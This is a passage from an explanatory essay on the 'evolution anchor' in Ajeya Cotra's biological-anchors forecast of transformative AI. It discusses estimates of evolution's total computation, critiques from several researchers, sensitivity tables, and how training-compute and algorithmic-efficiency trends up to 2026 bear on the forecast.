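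Modern AI training also gets more information from each trial. Natural selection acts only on how well the whole animal did. The usual method for training neural networks calculates how a small change to each setting would affect the network's errors, using about three times the computation of running the network once. Getting the same information by changing the settings one at a time would take about a billion runs for a network with a billion settings. Ahuja and Schmidt list the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms among the criticisms of Cotra's estimate, and credit this criticism to the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn.

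In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that people will probably design most of the learning algorithm and use automated search mainly to adjust its settings. Evolution had to find both by trial and error.

Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding this waste could plausibly save many orders of magnitude, perhaps 5, 10 or 25, but they found no good way to estimate how many. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would more than cancel Erdil's correction for six equal hard steps, while saving 25 would reduce his figure of 10^45 FLOP to 10^20, less than a modern AI chip performs in two days.

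AI systems have achieved a great deal with far less computation than evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that training OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By Cotra's count, the world's nematodes perform that much in about two seconds. However, GPT-4 learned from text that people had written, so it started with the results of human thought, which evolution had to produce from nothing.

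## How the figure has been used in forecasts of AI

Cotra wanted a probability for every amount of computation that might be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She made a separate distribution for each of her six anchors and averaged them, giving more weight to the ones she found more plausible:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes from birth to age 32, with a large upward adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
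| Short horizon | A neural network somewhat larger than the brain that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
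| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | | 10% |

A horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word in a sentence, but may be years for running a company.

The evolution anchor is the conservative end of the forecast. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the amount of computation given by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model. More might be needed if the model had to be far larger than a brain or required much more data than current trends suggest, and the evolution anchor allows for both possibilities. Including it raises the total probability to 90%. For the remaining 10%, she assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century.

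Cotra's main reason for the 90% was that AI had already learned some things animals do, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP. By her estimate, evolution did that much computation in under a second, so an AI that learned only as efficiently as evolution should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. She could see a case for putting 25% on "none of these" instead of 10%, but not 50%.

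### What moving the anchor would do

Cotra used 10^41 FLOP both as a soft ceiling and as the centre of a distribution with 10% of the weight. That distribution has a spread of at least five orders of magnitude and leans towards lower values because engineers might do better than natural selection. She did not also lower its centre, partly because that would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed odd for a hypothesis that assumes less efficient training methods.

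With only 10% of the weight, the anchor's position can't matter much. As an approximation, suppose its distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. The anchor then adds this much to the probability that a given amount of computation is enough:

| Centre of the anchor | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | 10^45 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^40 (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
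| 10^41 (Cotra) | 1.0% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 10^45 (Erdil) | 0.2% | 2.1% | 5.0% |

The first column is roughly the middle of Cotra's overall distribution. Moving the anchor to Erdil's figure lowers the probability there by less than one percentage point, and the largest change at any level is about three points, near 10^43 FLOP. Moving the anchor to Ahuja and Schmidt's figure instead never changes the probability by more than 0.6 points.

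The blogger Scott Alexander ran a broader test in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, changing the weights of the anchors and the assumptions about spending, economic growth, chip prices and algorithms. This moved the median date for transformative AI from 2052 to about 2065. In a later retrospective on the same blog, he reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He also gives the evolution anchor there as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's figure, not Cotra's, but the mistake doesn't affect his conclusions.

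Whether a revision raises or lowers the ceiling matters more than its size. If 10^41 FLOP has a 90% chance of being enough, 10^45 has at least that chance, so Erdil's higher figure makes the claim that the ceiling is enough safer but less useful. Ahuja and Schmidt lower the ceiling to 2 × 10^40 without explaining why, which makes the claim stronger, so it needs more evidence than they provide.

### How much a higher ceiling matters on the way up

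Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, argued that even a very high upper limit on the computation needed for AI could affect the probabilities assigned to smaller amounts. He made the argument in the comments under a post by Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was replying to criticism of the forecast from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. A commenter asked what would change if repeating evolution by brute force took 10^60 operations instead of 10^43.

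Christiano answered that if all we know about a number is that it lies between A and B, we should spread our probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between them. Each one then gets

1 / log₁₀(B / A)

If the probability is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between present computation and the ceiling, each gets 5% when there are 20 and 2.5% when there are 40. He considered this a large change. By the same rule, if 10^43 FLOP is enough and 10^23 is not, there is about a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough.

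One commenter found it wild to assume that the best possible method would be halfway down from the obvious one, since that isn't true of some simple problems where both are known. The commenter also argued that a search like evolution's would achieve almost nothing with only slightly more computation than AI companies had, so it gave no reason to expect success at that level. Neural networks might succeed there, but they are a different method, and a limit on brute-force evolution does not apply to them.

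Christiano replied that he meant a first guess for someone with no other evidence, and that nobody is in that position. He thought a slow method for solving a problem is often an important sign that the problem is solvable. He also thought that reductions as large as one from 10^40 to 10^30 operations are routine for the kinds of algorithms he had in mind, and that the running time of one method is often a useful guide to the running time of a very different one.

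The commenter is right about neural networks alone, since they might stop improving and never reach general intelligence at any size. But if brute-force evolution would work with 10^43 FLOP, the method that needs the least computation needs no more than that, and a forecast of when AI will arrive depends on that method. The even spread is the weaker part of Christiano's argument, because little supports it except the lack of other evidence.

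The ceilings discussed here are closer together than the ones in that exchange. If probability is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and the ceiling, each order of magnitude gets 5.8% with a ceiling of 2 × 10^40, 5.6% with 10^41 and 4.5% with 10^45.

### Objections to using biology at all

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay of December 2021. He wrote that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We recognize that inference as silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we fail to notice because we don't understand how either uses it. His historical example is Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that computers would match the brain's processing power, and therefore human intelligence,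 by 2010. Computers had the predicted processing power by then but had not matched human intelligence.

This is a strong objection to treating 10^41 FLOP as a best guess, but a weaker one to treating it as a ceiling. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called evolution's total irrelevant "except as an extreme upper bound". Yudkowsky himself suggested that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, which puts the requirement below evolution's total, and he expected new methods to move closer to childhood.

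Even using the figure as a ceiling requires an assumption that links biology to engineering. In the same debate, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy described one possibility, that AI researchers always find the best method for the computation they have soon after they get it. They would then match evolution with the same amount of computation if evolution used the best method, and with less if it used a worse one. Kosoy was suspicious of a related assumption, that performance rises smoothly with computation even when researchers switch to very different methods.

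In a comment on Erdil's post, Cannell objected that a theory should account for what has already happened. He argued that anyone who expected AI to need as much computation as evolution would not have predicted the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He therefore thought that the evolution anchor was too improbable to consider and that including it seriously undermined Cotra's report. In his own model, an AI system matches a part of the brain once its developers have enough computation to train a network that does the same job.

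Erdil replied that nobody was saying AI needs that much computation. The figure is an upper bound on what it might need, and Cotra did not use it as her central estimate.

Erdil is right about the ceiling. Cotra's argument from AlphaStar uses much the same evidence as Cannell's, but she concluded that 10^41 FLOP is probably more than enough, while he concluded that it is the wrong number. Cannell's objection does apply to the 10% chance she gave the evolution anchor of being roughly the true requirement. Dropping the anchor and scaling up the other weights would raise the chance that 3 × 10^34 FLOP is enough from about 50% to about 54%.

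### Training runs in late 2026

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor and 18 below Erdil's figure.

In May 2022, Epoch AI compared the anchor with Google's language model PaLM, whose training took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 17 orders of magnitude less. Three years later, the largest known training run, Grok 4, took 200 times as much computation as PaLM, which narrowed the gap by only about two orders of magnitude.

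Some of the most capable models have used less computation than Grok 4. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that the figure covers all stages of training. In the discussion there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable and 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next large model.

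Computation alone is also a poor guide to how good a model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Models trained with about this much computation can do a great deal. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the web browser Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they repaired. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of test results in the same period. But when Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

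The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs would use 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years and 10^45 in about 26. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model adds little to the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper, because if it gets cheap enough, even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable.

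The energy required makes such a long extrapolation implausible. At the efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin chips on 16-bit numbers, 10^41 FLOP would take 6 × 10^28 joules, as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 16,000 years. Even at the practical limit of efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate for silicon, it would take about 90 years of that sunlight. No company could do a training run that large with conventional chips, so if AI did need 10^41 FLOP with the methods of 2020, it could not be built until there were better methods or a different kind of computer.

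### Which parts of the forecast held up

Cotra's forecast was most wrong about how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates that they became about three times as efficient each year. She was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall. Alexander, in his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, credits her with seeing that progress would come largely from building bigger computers.

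Cotra based her rate of progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy. This means the requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had no simple test of it to aim at. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program's accuracy had become easy.

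Growth in computation and better algorithms together multiplied what developers could do by 10.7 a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6. Because the error compounds, the increase over six years is a factor of 1.5 million instead of about 2,200. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

Algorithmic progress matters more to the forecast than the choice between 10^41 and 10^45 FLOP. Cotra's anchors estimate the computation needed for training with 2020 methods, and better algorithms lower that requirement every year. At a factor of three a year, six years of progress lower it by almost three orders of magnitude, which is most of the difference between her figure and Erdil's. Nobody has measured whether a search like evolution's would have improved at that rate.

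Alexander is less convincing when he says that AI has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He argues that models can now do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being generally intelligent. But Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets in training, and a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word may still do long tasks. Her median for that anchor, 10^31 FLOP, is also 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

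### A ceiling far above current systems

A model's success with 5 × 10^26 FLOP is not evidence that the true requirement is above the ceiling of 10^41. If anything, the success of these models makes Cotra's 90% look too cautious, for the same reason that AlphaStar's did.

An estimate of evolution's total computation becomes a less informative ceiling as AI models gain abilities. Once a model can do something, the computation used to train it is an upper bound on the computation needed to learn that ability. GLM 5.3 can attack a web browser, so a developer needs no more computation for that ability than GLM 5.3's developers used, and the estimate for evolution adds nothing to that bound.

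If engineers can do at least as well as evolution, the ceiling still limits how much computation could be needed for abilities that no model has yet, such as meeting Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But over the next few years, AI companies will choose among training runs of perhaps 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP. Christiano's even spread of probability, starting from the computation used to train Grok 4, gives each order of magnitude 7.0% with a ceiling of 10^41 FLOP and 5.5% with a ceiling of 10^45. A forecaster can learn much more about those runs from how recent models improved as their developers added computation and better algorithms.
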